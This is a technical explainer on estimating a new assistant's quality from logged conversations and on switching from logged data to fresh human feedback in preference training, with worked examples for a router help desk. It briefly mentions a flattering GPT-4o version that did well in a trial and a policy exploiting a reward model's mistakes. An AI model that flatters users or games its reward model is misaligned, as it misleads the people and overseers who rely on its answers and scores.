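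Suppose that for one common question the old assistant gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, while the candidate gives them 20% and 80% of the time. A solves the problem in 50% of cases and B in 60%. A log of 1,000 cases with exactly these proportions looks like this:

| Reply | Cases | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 100 |
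| B | 100 | 60 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 480 |

The estimate is 580/1,000, or 0.58, which is correct because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. The old assistant's success rate is 0.51.

For this to work, the recorded propensities must be right, and the old assistant must have had some chance of giving every reply that the candidate might give. Future requests must resemble the logged ones. The record must also include everything that influenced both the choice of reply and the outcome.

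Even when all this holds, the estimate is noisy. Another log of the same size could easily contain 90 B replies instead of 100. With the same success rates, the estimate would drop to 0.533, only because B came up less often than expected. Self-normalised weighting fixes most of this by dividing by the sum of the weights rather than by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

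With 90 B replies it gives 0.578. It makes the same assumptions as plain weighting and adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size in the example is about 155, so the self-normalised estimate from 1,000 logged cases is about as precise as trying the candidate on 155 customers. Its margin of error is roughly eight points either way, more than the candidate's seven-point lead. The estimate is right, but the company couldn't be confident from this log that the candidate is better.

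A doubly robust estimate adds a reward model $\hat q(x,y)$, which predicts the outcome of each reply. The model's predictions for the candidate's replies give a first estimate, and the weighted errors on logged replies correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,y) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model is right about A but predicts 70% success for B, the first estimate is 0.66. The reward model predicts 70 successes among the 100 logged B replies, but there were only 60, so the correction is 8 × (−10)/1,000 = −0.08, which brings the estimate to 0.58. The method is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is right, but it can be badly wrong if both are wrong.

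*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) is the standard source for learning from this kind of data, in which the outcome is known only for the output shown. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights to control the noise, which introduces some bias. In the example, a cap of 5 would lower the plain estimate to 0.40. They also point out that estimates can be much less reliable for some candidates than for others. A candidate unlike the old system gets a noisier estimate, so a team that tests 20 candidates and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose one that scored well by chance. Their method, counterfactual risk minimisation, adds a penalty for the estimate's variance, which favours candidates that the log covers well.

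### Replies that the old system never gave

Now suppose the old assistant always gave A, and the log has 1,000 A replies, 500 of them successful. The candidate still gives B 80% of the time. B could work always or never, so the candidate's success rate could be anything from 10% to 90%. Plain weighting gives 10%, as if B always failed, while self-normalised weighting gives 50%, as if B worked as well as A. A doubly robust estimate relies entirely on the reward model's prediction for B.

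The effective sample size is 1,000 because all the weights are equal, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The average weight is more useful here, because it should be close to 1 and is 0.2 in this log.

This situation is common because companies prefer to show users only their best output. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, describe production systems for translation and similar tasks that always show the most likely output, and discuss two ways around the problem.

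One approach relies on accidental variety in what users type. Even if the system always translates a given sentence the same way, similar sentences get different translations that share words, so a model might learn which words suit which contexts. Training treats every logged propensity as 1 and weights each reward by the new model's probability of the output.

The other is to fix specific problems with such training. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can score well by raising the probability of every logged output that earned any reward, including very poor ones. Stopping training early helps, as does self-normalisation, which lowers the score when the learner raises the probability of a poor output. The basic objective also doesn't actively discourage bad outputs. Subtracting the average reward makes below-average outputs count as negative, and a doubly robust objective uses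 a reward model to score outputs that aren't in the log.

Kreutzer and colleagues report that self-normalisation worked with real human feedback for turning questions into database queries, and that the doubly robust version did best in a translation experiment. But learning from five-star ratings of translated product titles failed. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the failure to unreliable ratings, since the same methods succeeded in simulation.

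These results are about training, where partial information can still help improve a model. They don't make an estimate of the finished model's performance trustworthy. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the old system was deterministic, or never gave some outputs, one can easily construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows. A company that can still change its old assistant should add some randomness, such as by sometimes showing the second-best reply to low-risk questions, and record the probability of showing each reply.

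### Why long answers make it worse

Small differences between models multiply over the tokens of a reply. If the candidate gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If each token is 2% less likely, the weight is about 1/24,000. If one reply in 1,000 has a weight of 20,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 1.1. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses the established name for this problem, the curse of the horizon.

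The same thing happens over a series of decisions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tests treatment policies on the records of 500 patients. For an untuned language model's policy, the effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient accounted for about 63% of the total weight, even with a cap on the weight of each step.

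Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this directly on chat answers in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, treated Llama 3.3 70B's answers as the log, and tried to estimate the quality of four other configurations. The table gives effective sample sizes as a share of the log, before and after smoothing the weights. The last column gives the share of logged answers that would be typical of the model under test, judged by the probability that model assigns to their tokens.

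| Model under test | Before smoothing | After smoothing | Logged answers typical of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful answers | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Smoothing made the effective sample sizes look excellent, but the estimates were still useless for choosing a model. They put pairs of models in the right order 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful model and should have been easy. Smoothing spreads the weight more evenly over the old answers, but it can't add the kind of answers the new model would write. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log alone unless at least 70% of its answers are typical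 of the new model.

The first row should have been 100% before smoothing, since the two models were identical. The researchers had recomputed the token probabilities afterwards instead of saving them, and they suspect that mismatched tokenisation and inconsistent results from the model provider caused the discrepancy.

### Smaller choices, ranked answers and similar meanings

Weighting is more likely to work if the team evaluates a choice among a few options instead of the full text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a coaching assistant, evaluating only its choice of tool and style. At most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. But the propensities were estimates, those for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average, and the log had only 23 sessions. The router company could use the same approach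 to decide when its assistant should hand a customer to a human, but it would learn nothing about the wording of the answers.

Ranked answers also help. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, consider a log in which a model gave several answers to each prompt and a person put them in order of preference. They estimate how often another model's first answer would also be the person's favourite among its answers. They compare a direct method, which trusts a reward model fitted to the rankings, with plain weighting and a doubly robust estimate. They also introduce versions that weight the set of answers and ignore the order in which the model listed them:

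$$\hat V_{\text{set}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\nu(S_t \mid x_t)}{\nu_{\log}(S_t \mid x_t)}\; \pi(a_t^* \mid S_t, x_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers shown, $\nu$ and $\nu_{\log}$ are the probabilities that the new and old models produce that set, and $a_t^*$ is the person's favourite. The last factor is the probability that the new model puts the favourite first. Ignoring order is valid if people's preferences depend only on which answers they saw, and it reduces noise because there are fewer sets than orderings. If a model has seven possible answers and shows all of them, there are 5,040 orderings but only one set, so every weight becomes 1.

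The first tests of the estimators used artificial problems with seven possible answers and usually 3,000 logged rankings. When the reward model had the right form, the set-based doubly robust estimate was the most accurate. When added noise made the reward model wrong, the direct method became less accurate than weighting, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy. The set-based doubly robust estimate was also consistently among the best at ranking policies. Policies trained to maximise these estimates did about as well as those trained with RLHF or DPO, though DPO was always among the best.

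Bhargava and colleagues also tested the methods on real text, using 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers per prompt. Microsoft's Phi 3 served as the old model, and the candidates were mixtures of Phi 3 and Llama 3. Set-based weighting was the most accurate when the list had more than two answers, and plain weighting was always the worst. With two answers, the direct method did well because the best two answers were usually about equally good, so even a constant guess of 50% was nearly right.

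The Nectar test is very different from free conversation because both models only assigned probabilities to the same seven answers, so the candidate could not produce a new one. The measure is also relative to the model's own alternatives, so a model whose answers are all equally bad gets the same score as one whose answers are all equally good.

A newer approach drops token probabilities and compares answers by meaning. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) assumes that people have judged some of the old model's answers and none of the new model's. Several small language models score both sets. The method then gives more weight to old answers that are close in meaning to the new ones, and uses the small models' weighted error on the old answers to correct their scores on the new ones.

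On Chatbot Arena data, this method estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 3 to 5 points, depending on how the small judges' scores were combined. A doubly robust estimate was off by 9 to 13 points, although it had to use estimated probability ratios because the real ones weren't available. A single large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was off by 15 points. The small-judge method assumes that judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. That assumption is risky for a help desk, where two reset procedures can differ by one button and only one works.

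### When users differed beforehand

Suppose the router company ran two models last year and sent most business customers to the newer one. Business customers solve 80% of their problems with either model, and home customers solve 50%. The newer model handled 800 business and 200 home conversations, and the older one handled 200 business and 800 home conversations. Their success rates are 74% and 56%, so the newer model looks 18 points better although the two are equally good.

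This is confounding, because something about the users influenced both which reply they got and the outcome. The company can remove it here by comparing the models separately for business and home customers, or by using propensities that depend on the type of customer. Neither method works if the log doesn't record what influenced the choice of reply. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, derives the same weighting formula for medical treatment and stresses that data alone can't confirm that every confounder was recorded. For instance, the health records used in a study of statins might omit patients' socioeconomic status, and researchers couldn't detect the resulting error from the data.

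This problem comes from routing rules, subscription tiers and users picking their own model. Random sampling within a single model doesn't cause it, because whether a customer gets A or B depends only on chance and the recorded context. Users' prompts can also confound a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their ratings may give jargon high scores for patients too.

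*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a small randomised experiment can deal with confounding if the team can also rerun each model on stored prompts. Because the experiment assigns models at random, it provides an unbiased rule for scoring answers. The team can then apply that rule to the rerun answers to estimate each model's value. The comparison is valid without the log, but the log can make the estimate more precise.

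The proof assumes single-round exchanges in which the stored prompt contains everything that affects the answer. It also assumes that the answers are of kinds that appeared in the experiment. In a long conversation, the user's expertise affects later messages and therefore later answers, so the proof doesn't apply. None of the six methods compared for using the log was best in every comparison.

### The order of tests before release

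The log-based estimate comes first because it takes almost no work. The company should calculate it separately for each kind of request, together with the effective sample size, the average weight and the share of logged answers that the candidate would typically give. When the choice is among a few common replies, the estimate may be enough to reject a bad candidate. It can miss faults in replies that the old assistant never gave. If it relies on the 6,000 thumb ratings, it also mostly reflects customers who rate replies.

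Next, the candidate answers a random sample of logged prompts, and raters compare its answers with the old assistant's without knowing which is which. This avoids the coverage problem because the answers are the candidate's own. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about five percentage points. Raters may not be able to tell whether the instructions fixed the router, and a confident wrong answer may impress them. Logged prompts also leave out questions that customers never thought to ask the old assistant, and prompts from later in a conversation still include the old assistant's earlier replies.

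A team can stretch its budget for human raters by using a language model as a judge, if it checks the model's scores against the raters'. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap judge score every fresh answer and used a small sample of expensive scores to correct its scores. The corrected scores put 94% of model pairs in the right order on average. Uncorrected scores put 91% in the right order, but their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The correction failed on a deliberately unhelpful model, overrating it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 expensive labels for each new model to see whether the correction still holds. The expensive scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict a better judge's scores, but it doesn't test how well a cheap judge would predict customers' ratings.

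The candidate can then run alongside the live model, receiving the same requests as they arrive while customers see only the live model's replies. This should reveal slow responses, crashes, failed connections to other systems and trouble with questions newer than the log. The company has to block the candidate's actions so that, for example, a customer isn't refunded twice. This test can't show how customers would react to the candidate's replies. Every conversation continues from the live model's reply, so a candidate that would confuse people on the second turn may look fine.

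Only a small randomised trial measures customers' reactions to the candidate itself. The company should assign customers rather than single messages, so that nobody switches between models halfway through a problem, and wait long enough to count second tickets. Detecting a rise from 51% to 58% with 80% probability takes about 790 customers in each group, while detecting a rise of two points takes nearly 10,000. A failure that affects one customer in a thousand has a 45% chance of not appearing at all in a group of 790. Short trials can also miss slow harms and favour a model that pleases people, as happened in 2025 when a flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's trial. A company that retrains every week won't have time to run every test at full size, so it should at least keep the raters' comparison and release each new version to a small random group first.

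## Moving from logged data to fresh feedback

Once the candidate has passed its tests and started answering real customers, the router company can collect judgements of the candidate's own replies. It could also keep training on the old log. Fresh feedback is worth paying for when the old assistant rarely gave the best replies, because the log then contains little evidence about them.

### Good answers that the log misses

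Suppose the best reply to "my internet is slow" asks the customer to plug a laptop into the router with a cable, which separates a Wi-Fi fault from a fault on the line. The old assistant suggested this in one reply out of 1,000. The chance that 400 logged replies to the question all miss it is

$$0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$$

This is a coverage problem, since the log probably lacks the output that a better policy would produce. If training on the log raises the probability of the cable test to 5%, the chance that at least one of 100 fresh samples includes it is $1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$.

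Most of this improvement comes from changing the model. To have a 95% chance of seeing the cable test at least once, raters would have to read 2,995 replies from the old assistant but only 59 from the new one. A company that hired raters without first using the log would pay them mostly to read mediocre replies.

Training on a log can promote a reply that the log doesn't contain, because replies share features. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give an example with three replies in *The Importance of Online Data*, and it fits the slow connection well. One reply suggests a restart, one suggests a restart and a cable test, and one suggests only the cable test. The log contains the first two, and customers preferred the mixed one. If the model scores replies by the suggestions they contain, DPO gives more weight to the cable test and less to the restart. Suppose each reply starts with a probability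 of one third. By the time the mixed reply is 7.4 times as likely as the restart, the probabilities are about 2% for the restart, 12% for the mixed reply and 87% for the cable test. Both logged replies have become less likely, and the model now usually gives a reply that nobody has judged.

Song and colleagues argue that this extrapolation is how DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both answers in its training pairs. But the extrapolation could just as easily be wrong. Perhaps customers liked the mixed reply because it offered two things to try. The log doesn't contain the feedback needed to check this, but a few dozen judgements of the new reply would probably be enough.

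### Fresh samples with old labels

Fresh feedback consists of new outputs and new human judgements of them. Most evidence for on-policy training covers only new outputs, scored by a reward model trained on old judgements.

To explain why new outputs help, Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a reply and the reference model's:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

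Global coverage requires this limit to hold for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every possible reply a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires it only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty needs only local coverage.

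The difference arises because DPO evaluates the policy only on logged replies, while reinforcement learning evaluates it on replies sampled from the policy itself. Suppose two logged replies are equally good and the reference model gives each of them almost 50% of the time. One new policy keeps the 50/50 split. Another gives each reply 45% of the time and produces nonsense the other 10%. DPO's loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two logged replies. In reinforcement learning, about one in ten samples from the second policy is nonsense. If the reference model produces that nonsense one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 1.06 for the second policy and close to zero for the first, so the KL penalty pushes the second policy back toward the reference model.

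The guarantee for reinforcement learning assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded and accurate on average over the reference model's replies. Under these assumptions, the finished policy's shortfall grows with the reward model's error multiplied by the local coverage limit, which can be very large. For example, with scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the theorem allows a KL divergence of up to 20. That is enough for a policy to always give a reply that has a probability of one in 485 million under the reference model. The proof therefore shows why sampling helps, but it doesn't justify trusting a reward model far from its data.

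Song and colleagues then added the missing check to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on old preference pairs as usual but also samples replies from the current model and applies a KL penalty to them. The new replies need no labels. They compared summaries of Reddit posts from two small Pythia models, and chat answers from Llama 3 8B, in which they trained only the last four layers:

| Measure | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
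|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model: win rate | n/a | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: win rate | n/a | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: KL divergence | n/a | 69 | 49 |
| Llama 3: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3: MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

On MT-Bench, HyPO only undid the damage from DPO. On summaries, it still won less often than PPO, which also scores its samples.

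In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when sampling is worth the effort. Each update used 64 replies, but they varied how stale those replies were by having the model write between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, the last update in a batch used replies from a model that was three updates old, which is still far fresher than logged data.

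In the first test, the true reward was higher for shorter replies, and the reference model rarely wrote very short ones. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results, even though the reward model was trained on old pairs. The advantage of fresh samples grew in a harder version, where 95% of the training answers were artificially truncated, so the preference data looked unlike the reference model's own replies. But freshness made almost no difference when the best replies were of average length, which the reference model already wrote often.

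The pattern held with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, where fresher samples again gave a higher reward. Tajwar and colleagues also found that training can reuse samples. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, because it ignores replies whose probability has already changed too much. Imitating the best of several samples improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many. Methods that lower the probability of bad answers, such as DPO, beat methods that only imitate good ones, and combining them with fresh samples gave a further gain.

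For the router company, this suggests sorting requests by how often the current model already answers them well. The company probably doesn't need fresh samples for requests about forgotten passwords, but it might for those about slow connections if the cable test is as good as it looks.

Later work mostly agrees that fresh sampling helps but shows that it isn't sufficient. In the simulations in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024), learning from fresh samples had the clearest advantage over DPO when the best policy was far from the reference model. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that a learner can sample from its current policy for thousands of rounds and still miss the best answer if it compares the wrong pairs.

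None of this measures what new human judgements add. Tajwar and colleagues point out that training on new samples with an old reward model is still offline learning in an important sense, because it adds no new information about people's preferences. If the old labels don't reflect customers' preference for the cable test, generating more replies that include the test won't reveal it.

### What old data saves, in theory

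Theorists have tried to calculate how many new judgements old data can replace. They usually measure regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with using the best policy from the start.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents HPO, which, unlike the similarly named HyPO, collects new labels. In each round, the current policy and a second policy each generate an answer to the same prompt, and a person chooses between the two answers. HPO then applies a version of DPO to all the new pairs collected so far and a sample of old pairs. An extra term pushes the policy toward answers unlike those of the second policy.

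In the simplest case, $d$ numerical features determine the reward, and the old data are uninformative about $d_{\text{hyb}}$ of them. After $T$ new comparisons, the gap between the policy and the best one is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

Without old data, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ would equal $d$. If the old data cover 75 of 100 features well, the bound is half as large or, equivalently, the learner needs a quarter as many new comparisons to reach the same bound. The old data don't have to contain any of the best policy's answers, because mediocre answers also help to identify which features matter.

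The bound assumes that the class of policies includes the best one and that no policy in it strays too far from the reference model's probabilities. It also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same reward function in the old and new data. Because the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, it is useful for comparing approaches but not for setting a budget. Bose and colleagues tested HPO only on an artificial problem with 500 possible answers. Starting with 500 old pairs, from which offline methods learned poorly, HPO came closer to the best policy than purely online methods did with the same total number of comparisons.

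The assumption of a single reward function fails for most logs. The old judgements may come from people who like using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or from a classifier that misreads complaints. Agnihotri and colleagues deal with this by modelling the earlier rater. The model's parameters include knowledgeability, which is how close the rater's idea of a good answer is to the one that matters now, and deliberateness, which is how consistently the rater chooses the answer they consider better. For two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2, a rater with a deliberateness of 10 picks the better one 88% of the time, compared with 55% for a rater with a deliberateness of 1.

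The method, warmPref-PS, turns the old comparisons into a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Competent raters' choices narrow this distribution far more than those of careless raters, which barely change it. In each round, the learner draws one reward function from the distribution, gives the answer that would be best under it, and updates the distribution with the score it receives. The learner therefore tries answers that might be excellent and avoids those that are almost certainly bad.

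Under the guarantee, regret shrinks as the old dataset grows and the earlier rater becomes more competent. With unlimited data from a near-perfect rater, regret no longer grows with the number of rounds. The proof assumes a fixed list of possible answers, rewards that depend linearly on known features, and old data in which every answer had some chance of appearing. The fresh feedback consists of numerical scores, while most language model training collects comparisons.

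In simulations with ten possible answers, five old comparisons from a mediocre rater cut regret by 25% to 50%. The method still beat its competitors when it had the wrong values for the rater's competence or had to estimate deliberateness from the old data. All the data were synthetic, but a team can borrow the idea cheaply by checking how often each source of old labels agrees with new raters on the same pairs, then giving more weight to the sources that agree more often.

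Old data can also consist of demonstrations. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method called BRIDGE that starts from an expert's demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate the expert and estimates how the environment responds to actions. It then defines a set of policies close to the imitating policy, large enough that it very probably contains the expert's policy. With more demonstrations, this set is smaller. BRIDGE then considers only policies in the set, and asks people to compare behaviour from the two policies whose comparison would be most informative.

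With $n$ demonstrations and $T$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any situation. With 100 comparisons, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 makes the first term about eight times smaller and the second ten times smaller. If the expert visits some situation only once in 1,000 tries, the second term stays large until there are well over 1,000 demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or preference learning from scratch.

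The bound goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. This is unsurprising because the expert is assumed to be optimal, and with unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert, imitation would be enough. The router company's old assistant is not optimal, and a tight boundary around it could exclude the policies the company wants. BRIDGE's logic suits the difficult chats that staff took over. But even there, the guarantee requires a finite number of situations and known features that determine people's preferences, and conversations meet neither condition.

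### Choosing which answers to compare

People can't compare every pair of answers, so the team has to choose which pairs to show them. A learner working from a fixed log should be pessimistic and avoid answers whose quality is uncertain, since it can't test them. With fresh feedback, it can be optimistic and try answers that might be very good. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called VPO that handles both cases with one term in its objective. When the learner can collect new data, the term favours reward estimates under which a high reward is achievable. When it can't, the term's sign flips and those estimates are penalised.

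Optimism alone can waste comparisons. In the online version of VPO, the current policy generates both answers. Li and Yan give an example with three answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. If the first comparison doesn't include the good answer, the learner remains unsure how the two bad answers compare with it. An optimistic learner favors uncertain answers, so it keeps comparing the bad ones with each other and learns nothing about the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the learner stays stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β. At a ratio of 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

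Other methods, XPO and SELM, compare the current policy's answer with one from the reference model. This fails when the reference model is poor. Suppose two new answers have rewards of 8 and 6 and the reference model's answer has a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new answers beat it 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell which new answer is better. If the new answers are compared with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a handful of comparisons is enough.

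Li and Yan solve this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Both policies improve over time, so the comparisons stay informative. Their regret bound avoids the exponential factor, but it grows at least with the square of the number of possible answers and covers only a single question with a fixed list of answers. It is worth little as a proof about language models, but having raters compare this week's model with last week's, rather than with one retired a year ago, seems a sound rule of thumb.

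Optimism also carries a risk that regret doesn't measure. An answer chosen because it might be excellent could instead tell a customer to erase the router's settings. The company can have raters check such answers first and show customers only those that pass.

### Why performance can drop at the switch

In robotics and control, learners often get worse when they move from logged data to live practice, sometimes losing most of what they had learned. The cause usually lies in the learner's value estimates, which are its predictions of total future reward.

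Offline methods often keep these estimates low for untried actions, to counter the overestimation that ruined the early dialogue models. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) shows how this caution can make performance worse when live practice begins. Suppose a robot has learned a grasp that works 60% of the time, but cautious training has set its value at 10%. During live practice, the robot tries a clumsy grasp that works 20% of the time. Because 20% is higher than the 10% estimate, the robot switches to the clumsy grasp, and it recovers only after correcting its estimate of the first one.

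Cal-QL prevents training from pushing the value estimates below the value of a known policy, such as the one that produced the log. If the old policy succeeded 50% of the time, the learned grasp keeps an estimated value of at least 50%, so the clumsy grasp no longer appears better.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, a method that skips offline training. It starts learning live with the log already in memory, and draws half of each training batch from the log and half from new experience. The batches therefore keep including old successes while the learner still performs poorly. A normalisation step in the value network stops estimates for unfamiliar actions from growing uncontrollably.

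Keeping the old data is inefficient because the learner continues to train on situations that its improved policy no longer encounters. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, find that the old data mainly protect the value estimates at the start of online training. Their method, WSRL, replaces the old data with a warm-up, in which the pretrained policy acts for a short time without updates to collect experience of its own behaviour. Training then continues on new experience alone.

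These results apply only partly to language models. Macuglia and colleagues note that research on moving from logged data to online training usually assumes a true reward signal. Whether a robot is holding a cup, for example, can be checked directly. Language models are usually trained on a reward model's estimates instead, which may be least accurate on the new model's replies, so further online training can make the new model worse.

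The problem of low value estimates matters mostly for PPO, which trains a value network alongside the policy. A team that uses PPO can sample replies from the first model and train the value network on them before updating the policy. DPO and methods that compare the scores of several replies to the same prompt don't have a separate value network.

A step like WSRL's warm-up is useful with any method. Before changing the first model, the team can have people judge a batch of its replies and refit the reward model on those judgments. Otherwise, the first updates optimize for scores on a kind of reply that the reward model wasn't trained on.

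Mixing old and new data can also work for customer conversations, but these logs go out of date, while recordings of a robot arm stay accurate as long as the arm doesn't change. If the refund period changed in June, a logged answer that gives the old period now teaches the model something false, even if customers liked it in May. The company should remove such records before mixing the data, because they are harmful at any ratio of old to new.

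### Two complete cases

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole process, from existing data to fresh feedback, with simulated agents. People could talk to the agents and give them instructions in a 3D world. Imitation learning had given the agents basic competence. This is equivalent to training a first model from a log, except that people had produced the behaviour the agents learned from.

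People then interacted with the agents, which produced new data on the agents' own mistakes. Annotators watched the recordings and marked when an agent made progress towards its goal or moved away from it. These marks are more informative than one rating per episode, since an agent can find the right object, pick it up and then carry it to the wrong room.

The team used these marks to train a reward model by comparing moments within the same recording. A mark of progress means the later moment should score higher than the earlier one, and a mark of regress means the opposite. The reward model was fitted to these comparisons using a Bradley-Terry model. The team then trained the agents by reinforcement learning against this reward model. The agents improved on all the team's measures, including the judgements of people who interacted with them live.

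The live judgements matter most, because a higher score from the reward model would have been weak evidence. The result supports the sequence as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of fresh interactions from the effect of reinforcement learning. A simulated world lets agents practise without harming anyone.

Comparing moments in a conversation might suit the router company, whose log has no ordinary preference pairs. A rater could mark where the customer got closer to a working router and where the conversation went off course. Each mark would give a comparison without a second answer. The marks would also partly reflect the customer's skill, since a knowledgeable customer can make progress despite a bad reply.

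*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe for language models. It starts with a model trained by imitation to follow instructions. In each round, the latest version of the language model writes several answers to a new set of prompts, a model of human preferences ranks them, and DPO trains the language model on pairs of a high-ranked and a low-ranked answer. This worked better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

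Their recipe is easy to copy because sampling, judging and training happen in separate steps. A company can stop after each round and test the model, which is harder when all three run together. But the judge was a model trained on existing preference datasets, because collecting human judgements in every round was too expensive for an open project. The work is therefore evidence for repeated sampling, like the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, but not for fresh human feedback. A company that copies the recipe should have people judge at least some of the answers.

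### When to switch

The clearest sign that fresh feedback is needed is that the reward model matches raters' preferences less often on the current model's answers than on logged ones. Suppose it picks the answer that raters prefer in 72% of 400 pairs from the log but only 58% of 400 pairs from the current model. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Further training against that reward model would mostly exploit its mistakes.

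Another sign is diminishing returns, which the company can check for by training one model on half the log and another on all of it. If raters can't tell the two models' answers apart, more logged data of the same kind probably won't help. The new model's answers may also have drifted so far from the log that fewer than 70% of the logged answers, the minimum Landesberg and Narayan recommend, are typical of it. In that case, the company can't use the log to test the new model either.

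Before paying for many labels, the company should check whether the current model sometimes does well. Raters can read eight of the model's responses to each of 50 difficult requests. If the best of the eight is often much better than the rest, training on fresh feedback can reinforce the better responses. If all eight are usually bad, the company needs demonstrations from its staff first. If all eight are usually good, it can spend the money on other requests.

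Different types of request can switch to fresh feedback at different times. A common request with good logged answers can stay on old data while requests about slow connections move to fresh feedback.

### How much old data to keep

No study has established the best mix of old and fresh pairs for language models. An even split is a reasonable starting point, because RLPD uses one and the theory behind HPO suggests using roughly as many old pairs as new ones, up to a constant it doesn't specify. But with 2,000 fresh pairs and 50,000 old ones, a full pass through the old data in even batches would use each fresh pair 25 times, and the model might memorise them. Three passes over the fresh pairs would need only 6,000 old ones, so the company could choose those it trusts most.

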